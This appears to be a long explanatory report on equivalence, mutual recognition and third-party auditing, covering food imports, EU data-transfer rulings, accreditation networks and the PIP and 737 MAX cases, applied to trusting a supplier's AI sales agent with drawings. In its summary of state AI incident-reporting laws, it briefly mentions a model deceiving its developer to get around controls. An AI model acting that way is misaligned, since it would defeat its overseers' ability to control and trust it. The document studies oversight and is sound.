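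The people who would be blamed for a leak also have to accept the arrangement. At the manufacturer, the purchasing manager may sign the contract, while the security team has to answer for lost drawings. If the security team had no say in the terms, it could demand its own inspection of every new version of the agent, much as OSHA insisted on its own visits. The arrangement also needs money for the first assessment. Suppose that assessment costs €24,000, plus €2,000 a year to keep it up to date, and replaces yearly visits costing €10,000. The manufacturer saves €8,000 a year and breaks even after three years. If the supplier replaces its whole system after two years, the manufacturer loses €8,000.

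A supplier with several workshops resembles the EU in the medicines annex. One workshop may keep drawings on a locked server, while another emails them to machinists. The manufacturer could assess each workshop separately and start working with those that pass. For this to work, the supplier's agent must be unable to send drawings to workshops that haven't passed. Otherwise, the drawings would be only as safe as they are at the weakest workshop.

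The boat annex shows that changes in the rules can cause problems. Suppose the manufacturer later forbids suppliers to use its drawings to train AI models. An old audit of whether the supplier shared drawings with other companies would not cover the new rule, even if the supplier had passed with no faults. The contract could set a date by which the auditor must check the new rule. Until then, the manufacturer could rely on the old audit for everything else.

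The companies should first check that they need a new arrangement. American boat builders already had certifiers they trusted, so they ignored the new ones. If the supplier already pays for a yearly audit that its other customers accept, the manufacturer may only need to ask for the audit to include two extra questions about the supplier's agent.

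## How does one side decide that another's rules are good enough?

Suppose the Dutch manufacturer keeps its confidential drawings on an encrypted server that only its design team can open. The Californian supplier instead lets its machinists read the drawings on workshop tablets that cannot save or forward files and that wipe themselves every night. An auditor applying the manufacturer's rules would have to fail the supplier, even though the drawings might be just as safe.

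Regulators handle this kind of difference with an equivalence determination, in which one side decides whether another's different rules achieve the same result as its own. The work usually has five steps:

1. The host states what it wants its own rule to achieve.
2. It compares the other side's rules, or their results, with that goal.
3. It checks that the other side enforces its rules in practice.
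4. It makes a decision, often with conditions such as an expiry date or a limit on which products qualify.
5. It reviews the decision as the rules and their enforcement change.

The United States goes through all five when it decides which countries may sell it meat.

### Meat and poultry

Article 4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires an importing country to accept another country's measures, "even if these measures differ from their own", when the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporter must also let the importer inspect and test.

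The importer sets the goal, and the exporter chooses how to meet it. The exporter must then prove that its method meets the goal, which favours the importer because it can always ask for more evidence. Inside the EU, by contrast, a government that wants to block a product must show that the product poses a risk.

The importer's goal can be hard to identify. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service describes the acceptable level of risk as "a societal judgment". Few countries publish how many illnesses from chicken they are willing to accept, so an exporter often has to infer the goal from the importer's detailed rules. That makes it harder to argue that a different rule would work as well.

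According to FSIS's *Equivalence Process Guidance*, the agency aims for the level of protection it applies at home. Exporters must also meet standards unrelated to food safety, such as humane handling and accurate labels. FSIS's *Ongoing Equivalence Verifications of Foreign Food Regulatory Systems* (2013) lists six parts of a country's system that the agency compares with its own: government oversight, legal powers and regulations, sanitation, hazard control during production, chemical residues, and tests for microbes.

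The agency first reviews the country's documents against two tests. According to FSIS, the country must meet the import requirements in the same or an equivalent manner, and its system as a whole must protect public health as well as the American system does. If the documents pass, FSIS audits the whole foreign inspection system on site. It then publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and issues a final rule. The agency keeps reviewing countries after approval, and FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* sets out what staff should do if a country fails to show that its system is still equivalent.

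China's poultry exports show how long this can take. In 2006 FSIS accepted China's system for processing poultry but not its system for slaughter. Chinese plants could therefore sell processed chicken to the United States only if the birds had been slaughtered in the United States or another approved country. Members of Congress objected, citing food scandals in China, and Congress barred the agency from spending money to carry out the rule. China complained to the WTO, where a panel ruled in 2010 that the United States had no risk assessment to justify the ban. FSIS reaffirmed its decision on processing in 2013 and accepted China's slaughter system only in 2019.

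FSIS could recognise one stage of production without the other because a processing plant can show where its birds came from. But its technical finding did not open the market while Congress objected.

### Comparing rules or comparing results

A host can check whether each of its requirements has a counterpart in the other side's rules, or whether those rules produce the same outcome as its own. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

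Suppose inspectors and then a laboratory check carcasses for contamination. In the importing country, inspectors miss 10% of contaminated carcasses and the laboratory misses 20% of those, so 2% reach the shops (0.10 × 0.20). In the exporting country, inspectors miss 20% but the laboratory misses only 5% of those, so 1% reach the shops (0.20 × 0.05). If the importing country compared the two systems line by line, it would reject the exporter's because its inspectors miss more, even though that system lets through half the share of contaminated carcasses. The calculation assumes that the laboratory is as likely to catch a contaminated carcass the inspectors missed as any other.

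FSIS has accepted differences of this kind. American slaughterhouses had to test carcasses for *E. coli* as a sign of faecal contamination, and the agency let several European countries test for a broader family of gut bacteria instead.

Line-by-line comparison is quick, gives the other side a clear list to work through, and leaves officials less room to favour a friendly country. But it can lead officials to approve a country whose laws match the host's word for word, even though that country employs too few inspectors to enforce them. Comparing outcomes avoids that mistake only if somebody can measure the outcomes.

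The manufacturer can't count unnoticed leaks the way a laboratory can count bacteria on meat. It could instead list the ways a drawing might get out and compare how well each company's rules block them. The supplier's tablets would stop a machinist from emailing a file but would protect less against theft, because someone who stole an unlocked tablet at noon could read that day's drawings. The supplier might fix this with a screen lock, which would cost much less than copying the manufacturer's whole system.

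### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The European Commission decides whether other countries' protections for personal data are equivalent to the EU's. If it finds a country's protections adequate, companies can send Europeans' data there without further safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions about the United States, mainly because of what the American government could do with the data.

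American companies joined Safe Harbour, which the Commission approved in 2000, by declaring that they followed a set of privacy principles. The US Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that broke its promise. But national security requirements overrode the principles, which did not apply to government agencies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how much data those agencies obtained from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States.

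In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court held that a foreign country's protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country could use different methods if they worked in practice. The Commission had examined companies' promises but had not established that American law limited the state's access to the data. The Court found that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy. It also objected to the lack of any legal remedy for people who wanted to see, correct or erase their data.

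The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. This time the American government gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson to handle complaints from Europeans. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court found that American surveillance programmes still went further than strictly necessary. The ombudsperson was part of the State Department and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies, so Europeans still had no independent body that could enforce their rights. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court struck down both arrangements because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy or redress.

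Redress affects how well a system works as well as how fair it is. Regulators miss breaches, and the people whose data is at stake have the strongest reason to look for them. If those people can't complain to anyone with power over the agency, a rule may go unenforced for years without the other side finding out.

The Court let companies keep using standard contract clauses for sending data abroad. But the sender must check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep its promises, and must stop sending data if it doesn't.

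The manufacturer should run the same check on its contract with the supplier. If the supplier rents its language model, the company that runs the model may store whatever the agent reads, and the confidentiality clause does not bind that company. An American court could also order the supplier to hand over drawings in a lawsuit. The manufacturer needs to find out who can override the supplier's rule, and whether the supplier could warn it in time to object.

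### The Data Privacy Framework

The Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. By then, President Biden had signed an executive order limiting surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and the US Attorney General had set up a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Europeans can take a complaint to the court after an intelligence official has reviewed it. They are never told whether anyone spied on them, only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

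Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. He argued that the new review court depended on the American executive and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court's judges had sufficient guarantees of independence and that judicial review after collection could be enough.

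The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023, so its judgment doesn't settle what a later review would find. In January 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was supposed to review how the complaints system worked, leaving the board without a quorum. A president can also revoke the executive order. According to BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge*, the judgment confirms that the Commission can keep reviewing the framework as American law changes.

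Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, seeking to overturn the judgment and annul the Commission's decision (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, described the framework as politically fragile and exposed to shifts in Washington.

The manufacturer takes a similar risk when it approves the supplier's agent. If the ban on sharing drawings with others depends on one manager's instruction, the next manager can withdraw it. The ban is safer to rely on if two departments must agree to lift it.

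### Swiss stock exchanges

Recognition can also end even when the rules and their enforcement are still good. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) examines what makes recognition between financial regulators work. Each state has an incentive to use its access to the other's market while letting its own standards slip, and the other state can't easily check. EU members rely on their common institutions to prevent this.

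Countries without such institutions have to protect themselves. They can choose their partners carefully, enforce the deal themselves, and set a time limit on it so that they can renegotiate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission took this approach in a 2008 arrangement with Australia, under which it could exempt certain Australian exchanges and brokers from some American requirements. The wider programme made little progress after the financial crisis worsened later that year.

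Verdier expects recognition between two countries to succeed only if both have well-developed markets, similar aims and a comparable ability to supervise. Enough companies must want access to the other market to give the deal political support, and the regulators must cooperate closely on supervision and enforcement. Recognition is unlikely to help a dominant country raise a smaller one's standards, because the smaller country has reasons to back out of its promises and nobody can verify that it keeps them.

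The EU and Switzerland appeared to meet these conditions. EU rules required investment firms to trade most shares on exchanges in the EU or on foreign exchanges that the Commission had recognised as equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission found that Swiss exchanges met the legal test but recognised them for only one year, although it had just recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no expiry date.

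The European Commission tied any extension of its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges to progress on a separate treaty about how Switzerland would follow EU law in areas such as transport and the free movement of people. It extended recognition by six months, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because the Swiss government had not approved the treaty, although nobody claimed that the exchanges had become worse.

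Switzerland had prepared a response, and from 1 July it banned EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. The EU's rule covered only shares regularly traded inside the EU, so it no longer applied to Swiss shares, and European firms could keep buying them in Zurich. Trade in Swiss shares moved from London and other EU centres to the Swiss exchange. In 2024 the EU narrowed its rule to shares with a European identification code, which removed most of the original problem.

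The Commission linked the two issues because it thought Switzerland should not gain more access to the EU's market without accepting common rules for updating that access and settling disputes. But the treaty did not cover stock exchanges, so the exchanges could do nothing to save their recognition. Verdier counts limited duration among the features that help two countries cooperate, because it lets them adjust the deal. But in the Swiss case, the expiry date mainly gave the Commission leverage in an unrelated negotiation.

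A manufacturer's purchasing manager could refuse to renew a supplier's confidentiality approval until the supplier cuts its prices. A supplier that expects this has less reason to spend money on earning the approval. The contract could guard against this by letting the manufacturer refuse renewal only over a stated fault in how the supplier protects drawings.

### Could a report to New York count in California?

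Some American states now have AI laws similar enough to test for equivalence. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". They may therefore apply to the company that built the supplier's language model, but not to the supplier or the manufacturer merely for using it.

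The two laws define such incidents in almost identical words (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A leaked drawing falls far below these thresholds.

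| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
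| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Accepts a federal rule instead | Yes, if the state designates it | Yes, if the state designates it and receives copies of reports |
| Accepts another state's rule instead | No such clause | No such clause |

The deadlines can differ by more than 12 days. Suppose a developer's security team has good reason to believe at noon on 4 January 2027 that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on 11 January. New York's report is due by noon on 7 January if the deadline runs from the earlier event. California's SB 53 does not define discovery, so its report could be due on 19 January if the developer "discovered" the incident on the 4th, or on 26 January if it did so on the 11th.

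In a line-by-line comparison, New York's rule could replace California's for most developers, because any report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. It would miss a few cases, because the RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's rule could not replace New York's, because its deadline is longer.

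A comparison by outcome is less clear, because the states' goals don't explain their deadlines. Both legislatures wanted authorities to learn of risks promptly. California's wrote that reports help the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's mentioned only monitoring. A government needs a report within days to respond to an incident, but could wait two weeks if it only wants to monitor trends. On the stated goals alone, California would have a stronger case than New York for New York's 72-hour deadline. New York's officials would need to say what they do with a report in the first two weeks before anyone could judge whether California's rule would serve New York as well.

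The two states' enforcement rules look similar and have the same gap. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so neither state could rely on the other to fine a smaller developer. The rules could also diverge, since New York's office can adopt further reporting requirements, which California would have to track.

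None of this changes what developers must do now. Both laws state that their duties are in addition to those under other laws, so a developer covered by both has to report to both states. Both ask for the same four things: the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can write one report within 72 hours and send it to both offices, so recognition would save it very little work.

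The states might gain more from sharing reports. New York's office may pass a report to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. SB 53 names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as possible recipients, which may not include agencies of other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Other states could then learn of an incident without accepting New York's rules or writing their own.

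### When a federal rule counts

Neither state accepts the other's rules, but both have a procedure for accepting federal ones. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), New York's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. The federal rule must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule instead. If the rule stops meeting these conditions, the office must revoke the designation. California's clause is almost the same, but unlike New York's, it doesn't require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, so California could accept a federal rule and then not hear about an incident from the developer.

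Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, also with a 72-hour deadline. The law's clause on federal rules goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's agency must designate any equivalent federal rules it finds, and that these can replace the state's requirements for reducing catastrophic risk and for outside audits, as well as those for incident reports.

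Congress had not passed such a law by the autumn. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would require incident reports. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, states might have no requirements left that a federal rule could stand in for.

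These clauses also handle enforcement in a way the manufacturer could copy. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated state law, so the state can act even if federal officials do nothing. The state therefore needs to judge only whether the federal rule is good enough, and doesn't have to trust federal enforcement.

The manufacturer could let the supplier follow its own confidentiality rule, with the tablets and nightly wipes, and make any breach of that rule a breach of their contract. It could also require the supplier to copy it on every notice about leaked files sent to other customers. Once it learned of a leak, the manufacturer could claim damages without waiting for the supplier to discipline itself.

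## Who checks the organisations that do the checking?

A contract that makes the Californian supplier pay for a leak helps the Dutch manufacturer only if somebody finds the leak. The manufacturer could ask for an outside auditor to visit the supplier every year and check how its staff and its sales agent handle drawings. But it would then have to rely on the auditor, which it may know no better than it knows the supplier. Regulators have the same problem with foreign laboratories and deal with it through accreditation, a formal judgement that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify.

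### From a valve to a worldwide network

Suppose the supplier also makes valves, and a laboratory in California tests whether they withstand the pressure printed on the label. A Dutch customer who reads the test report needs to know whether the laboratory can measure pressure properly. An accreditation body checks this by regularly sending assessors to the laboratory to watch tests and examine the equipment and the staff's qualifications. The Netherlands has one such body, the Raad voor Accreditatie, and the United States has several.

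The Dutch customer has probably never heard of the American accreditation body either, so accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Regional groups organise most of these evaluations, and a worldwide organisation evaluates the regional groups. On 1 January 2026, Global ACI replaced the two previous worldwide organisations, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF for certifiers. Under its arrangement, accreditation bodies agree to recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent (Global ACI, 2026). Laboratories and certifiers cannot join the arrangement themselves.

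This structure avoids many separate agreements. If 1,000 operators of AI agents each made an agreement with every other, they would need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 agreements. Each side would also have to examine the other, which makes 999,000 examinations. A shared scheme needs 1,000 memberships. If 50 auditors examined the operators, and 10 accreditation bodies examined the auditors and then one another, there would be 1,060 examinations, one for each organisation.

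Few operators would deal with all 999 others, so the real saving would be smaller. If each had 20 counterparties, they would need 10,000 separate agreements, still ten times the number of memberships. Accreditation bodies had a similar reason to form a network. According to the OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, 36 of them signed the laboratory arrangement in 2000. They would have needed 630 agreements if each pair had signed its own.

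### A week with the evaluators

IAF/ILAC (2025) sets out how accreditation bodies evaluate each other. The body under evaluation writes a detailed self-assessment and submits its documents at least three months before the visit. The evaluators come from other accreditation bodies and must not have worked for or advised the body under evaluation in the previous three years. They try to keep the visit to one week.

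During the visit, the evaluators read files and check, for example, that the accreditation body sends assessors who know the field they are assessing. They also watch its assessors at work in a laboratory or at a certifier. In each evaluation after the first, they must watch assessments for at least half of the types of accreditation that the body offers, and must cover every type within two successive evaluations.

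The body then has to correct the faults they found. Independent reviewers examine the report, and a committee that includes no one from the body or the evaluation team makes the decision. Approval normally lasts four years. A body that doesn't correct its faults can be suspended for up to six months or removed. EA (2026), the European network of accreditation bodies, reports that it suspended San Marino's body and ended its membership in November 2025 because the body no longer met the requirements.

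The procedure has some weaknesses. Each evaluator works for a body that its peers will evaluate later, which is a reason to be lenient. Outsiders normally see only whether a body is on the list, because the reports are confidential. And when evaluators review how a body accredits certifiers, the rules have them watch only the assessment at the certifier's office, so they don't see the certifier inspect a factory.

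### What members have to accept

ILAC (2022) listed the duties of the laboratory network's members. Each member had to treat an accreditation by any other member as equivalent to its own, accept the resulting certificates for its own purposes, and encourage users in its country to accept them too. It also had to investigate complaints from other members, report significant changes in its operation, and supply evaluators.

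These duties fell on accreditation bodies, and ILAC stated that they had no binding effect in national or international law. A customs office or a customer could still reject a certificate. DAkkS (2026), Germany's accreditation body, says that under the new network, too, test results gain recognition only when a law or a contract refers to the arrangement. If the manufacturer wants an accredited auditor, its contract with the supplier has to require one.

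Members also disagreed about what to do when a network rule conflicts with national law. DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* describes how 41 European accreditation bodies demanded changes to the new organisation's statutes and raised the possibility of leaving. EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) reports that the revised text gives national law precedence. Members were due to vote on it in June 2026, and Global ACI (2026) announced in September that DAkkS had joined. A shared scheme for AI operators would need a similar clause, since a court order can override its rules too.

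### Four links at 95%

Every layer of checking can fail. An audit certificate for the supplier would depend on four links:

- The supplier shows the auditor honest records.
- The auditor spots problems in them.
- The accreditation body approves only capable auditors.
- The network removes accreditation bodies that do poor work.

Nobody has measured how often each link is sound, but suppose it is 95% of the time. If the four links fail independently, all of them are sound 0.95⁴ of the time, or about 81%, so nearly one certificate in five would depend on at least one bad link. The supplier might still protect the drawings in those cases, but the certificate would be weak evidence that it does.

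The links may not fail independently. The chain would be sound 95% of the time if all four always failed together, and 80% of the time if no two ever did. Shared failures therefore make a single chain look better, but they are dangerous for a manufacturer with many suppliers.

Suppose the manufacturer has 100 suppliers, each with its own records, and all of them use the same auditor, accreditation body and network. On average, about 19 certificates depend on a bad link, the same as with 100 separate chains. But about 86% of the time the three shared links are sound and only around five certificates are bad. In the other 14% of cases all 100 are bad, so the manufacturer can't switch to a supplier with a sound certificate.

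A second audit is also less useful when both auditors make the same errors. If two auditors each miss 10% of leaks independently, only 1% of leaks get past both. If both interview the same manager and read the same policy, they may miss the same leaks, and close to 10% may get past both. The second auditor should look at different evidence, such as a record of the files that left the supplier's network.

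### The breast implants of Poly Implant Prothèse

One of the worst failures of this kind of checking involved a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reports that PIP sold breast implants for almost two decades before investigators discovered that it was passing off low-grade industrial silicone as a much more expensive medical product. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

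EU law required an outside certifier for such implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that TÜV certified PIP's quality management system and its design file, the documents that describe the product. TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Before the inspectors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared paperwork for the approved gel. TÜV did not have the finished implants tested.

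TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. A patient who took the certificate as evidence of what was in her implant was relying on a check that nobody had made. Yet TÜV could have found the fraud without opening an implant, by comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its output. PIP bought too little of the gel to fill all the implants it made.

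The courts took ten years to get this far:

| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | French commercial court | TÜV must compensate patients and distributors |
| 2015 | French appeal court | TÜV is not liable, and women must repay the damages |
| 2017 | European Court of Justice | Certifiers must act on warning signs, but have no general duty to test devices |
| 2018 | France's highest court | The 2015 decision is overturned |
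| 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV must compensate several hundred victims |
| 2023 | France's highest court | Judgments of three appeal courts are quashed in whole or part, and a court in Lyon must rehear the case |

Under the 2017 ruling, a certifier also has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine a manufacturer's business records, but it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations once there is evidence that a device may not comply. Taylor Wessing (2017) noted that the judgment left liability to national courts, which apply different rules. The French courts then disagreed among themselves. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV contested the 2021 judgment, though it noted that the court had rejected many of the claims. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* describes the company as another victim of PIP's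 fraud.

TÜV had said that it checked PIP's raw material records, and this counted against it in the 2018 decision, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. The manufacturer should therefore ask its auditor for a list of exactly what it examined, as well as a verdict. The list would show what nobody had checked, and it would give the manufacturer a clearer claim if the auditor had not done what it said.

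Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device laws. The regulation that followed in 2017 requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a manufacturer bought or made matches the number of finished devices. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join national authorities in assessing certifiers.

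The stricter rules left too few approved certifiers to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU gave device makers several more years to comply. A scheme for AI agents could run short of auditors in the same way if it set high standards all at once.

An auditor of the supplier's agent could compare quantities in the same way. The company that runs the agent's language model bills for every request. If the bill shows 900,000 requests in a month and the agent's log shows 600,000, the log is incomplete or something else is using the account. The supplier would find it harder to hide this mismatch than to hide a policy violation from an auditor who reads only the log.

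### When the checked party pays

PIP chose its certifier and paid for the inspections. Most certification works this way, because the company that wants the certificate is the obvious one to pay for it. But an auditor that fails a client may lose the client.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of €10,000 a year from the supplier and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Failing the supplier would end the contract and cost the auditor €50,000. Passing a bad supplier would cost it €1 million in damages and lost business if this were discovered. A purely self-interested auditor would then be honest only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 5%. Many auditors care about doing good work, but a scheme should not depend on all of them doing so.

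Experimental evidence suggests that auditors hired by the firms they check under-report violations, and that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and monitored can reduce this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much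 of the improvement came from changing who paid.

The rules for AI certifiers deal with only part of this problem. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of them. Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their clients' internal audits. They must also show that financial pressure does not compromise their judgement. But the client still pays the fee, agrees the audit dates in advance and can object to particular auditors.

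Accreditation bodies charge fees too, so one could attract certifiers by being lax. EU law guards against this by giving each member state a single accreditation body and forbidding those bodies to compete. Competition was one of the European members' concerns about Global ACI, and EA reports that the revised text also bars the new organisation from competing in the market.

The manufacturer, rather than the supplier, could choose the auditor. If an audit costs €12,000 and the supplier has 20 customers who care about confidentiality, they could each pay €600 and draw an accredited auditor at random. The supplier could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. It would have to let an auditor it did not choose see its systems, and it might agree to this if 20 customers asked together but not if only one did.

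### Certificates and audits for AI

Several kinds of outside assessment for AI exist or will soon start. They cover very different things, and none was designed to establish whether one company's sales agent keeps drawings secret.

| Assessment | What it covers | Who does it | Does it reach a particular agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certifier that the organisation hires | Only indirectly, through samples of evidence |
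| Accreditation using ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether the certifier is competent and impartial | An accreditation body | No |
| Assessment under the EU's AI Act | A high-risk AI system | The system's provider or an outside body | Yes, but only for high-risk systems |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A large developer of frontier AI models | An independent auditor | No, unless the developer runs the agent |

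ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system within an organisation of any size (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023). The organisation needs policies, people with clear responsibilities, and a process for finding and reducing risks. Canada's standards council contrasts this with "assessing a single tool" (Sartoretto, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, 2025).

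The certifier first reads the organisation's documents, then checks that the system works in practice and that the organisation follows its own policies. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the first two years. NABCB's checklist requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise labels on products, processes or services. The supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that it has a certified AI management system, but not that its sales agent is certified.

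The yearly visits are also infrequent given how quickly agents change. The supplier must tell its certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, but it may not count a new language model as one. The supplier can withhold source code and other sensitive records, and the certifier must then decide whether it can still do a proper audit.

The manufacturer could also use this certification to get assurance about a specific control. Each certificate cites a version of the "statement of applicability", in which the organisation lists the controls it applies. NABCB's checklist allows an audit to cover controls beyond those in the standard, so the supplier could add one that stops drawings from being sent to anyone except approved recipients, and ask the certifier to test it. The manufacturer would then need to see the statement and the audit findings, because the certificate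 alone would not show whether that control was included.

The Canadian council reached a similar conclusion after a pilot project. Sartoretto writes that the standard is intentionally general, and that riskier uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as in forestry and food safety. For drawings, such a scheme could specify how many outgoing files an auditor must trace and how to choose them. Otherwise one auditor might trace 500 files while another just reads the confidentiality policy, and both could issue the same certificate.

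ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for certifiers. An audit team must understand AI and the technical side of what it audits, and the certifier may not pass the work to another company. A national accreditation body checks that certifiers meet these requirements. ILAC's aim was "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it had secured accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. It may have wanted all three because some customers still prefer an accreditation body they know.

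The EU's AI Act sets requirements for individual systems. Before selling a system the Act classes as high-risk, a provider must meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping, security and human oversight. A substantial change requires a new assessment. In most of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body does it for some systems that identify people by their physical features, and for AI in certain products that already need outside certification. An agent that quotes prices for machined parts probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would not require this kind of assessment for it.

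Assessment bodies outside the EU can do this work only if their country has an agreement with the EU, so a Californian laboratory could not apply on its own. Such bodies must also meet the same requirements as European ones, or equivalent requirements. These arrangements have little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

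Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster points out. The audits could help the supplier choose a model, because an outsider will have examined the company that built it. But the supplier writes the agent's instructions, connects the agent to the file server and decides who can receive a drawing. If the supplier lets the agent email any file to any address, a clean audit of the model's developer won't stop the agent from sending a drawing to someone who shouldn't have it.

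## How can reliance be withdrawn when the other side fails?

Suppose an auditor finds that the Californian supplier's sales agent has been emailing the Dutch manufacturer's drawings to an unapproved subcontractor. The manufacturer has to stop its own agents from sending more files, find out which have already leaked, and decide what the supplier must do before business resumes. It might also have to act on weaker evidence, such as a warning from another customer. Aviation regulators, browser makers and the European Commission have all stopped relying on somebody else's approvals, for very different reasons.

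### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new aircraft design needs approval from its home authority, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under an agreement in place since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then "validates" the design, checking mainly what is new or where European rules differ and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, so EASA also relies on Boeing.

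The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It acted on data from a single sensor, so a fault there could trigger it repeatedly. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical during the original validation. EASA concentrated on the engines, the electronic wing spoilers and the cockpit displays instead.

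Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as less than hazardous, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. Business Jet Traveler describes a congressional finding that a Boeing employee with FAA duties raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A regulator that checks only what is new depends on the other side to identify it. The manufacturer would have the same problem if it reviewed only the changes its supplier chose to list.

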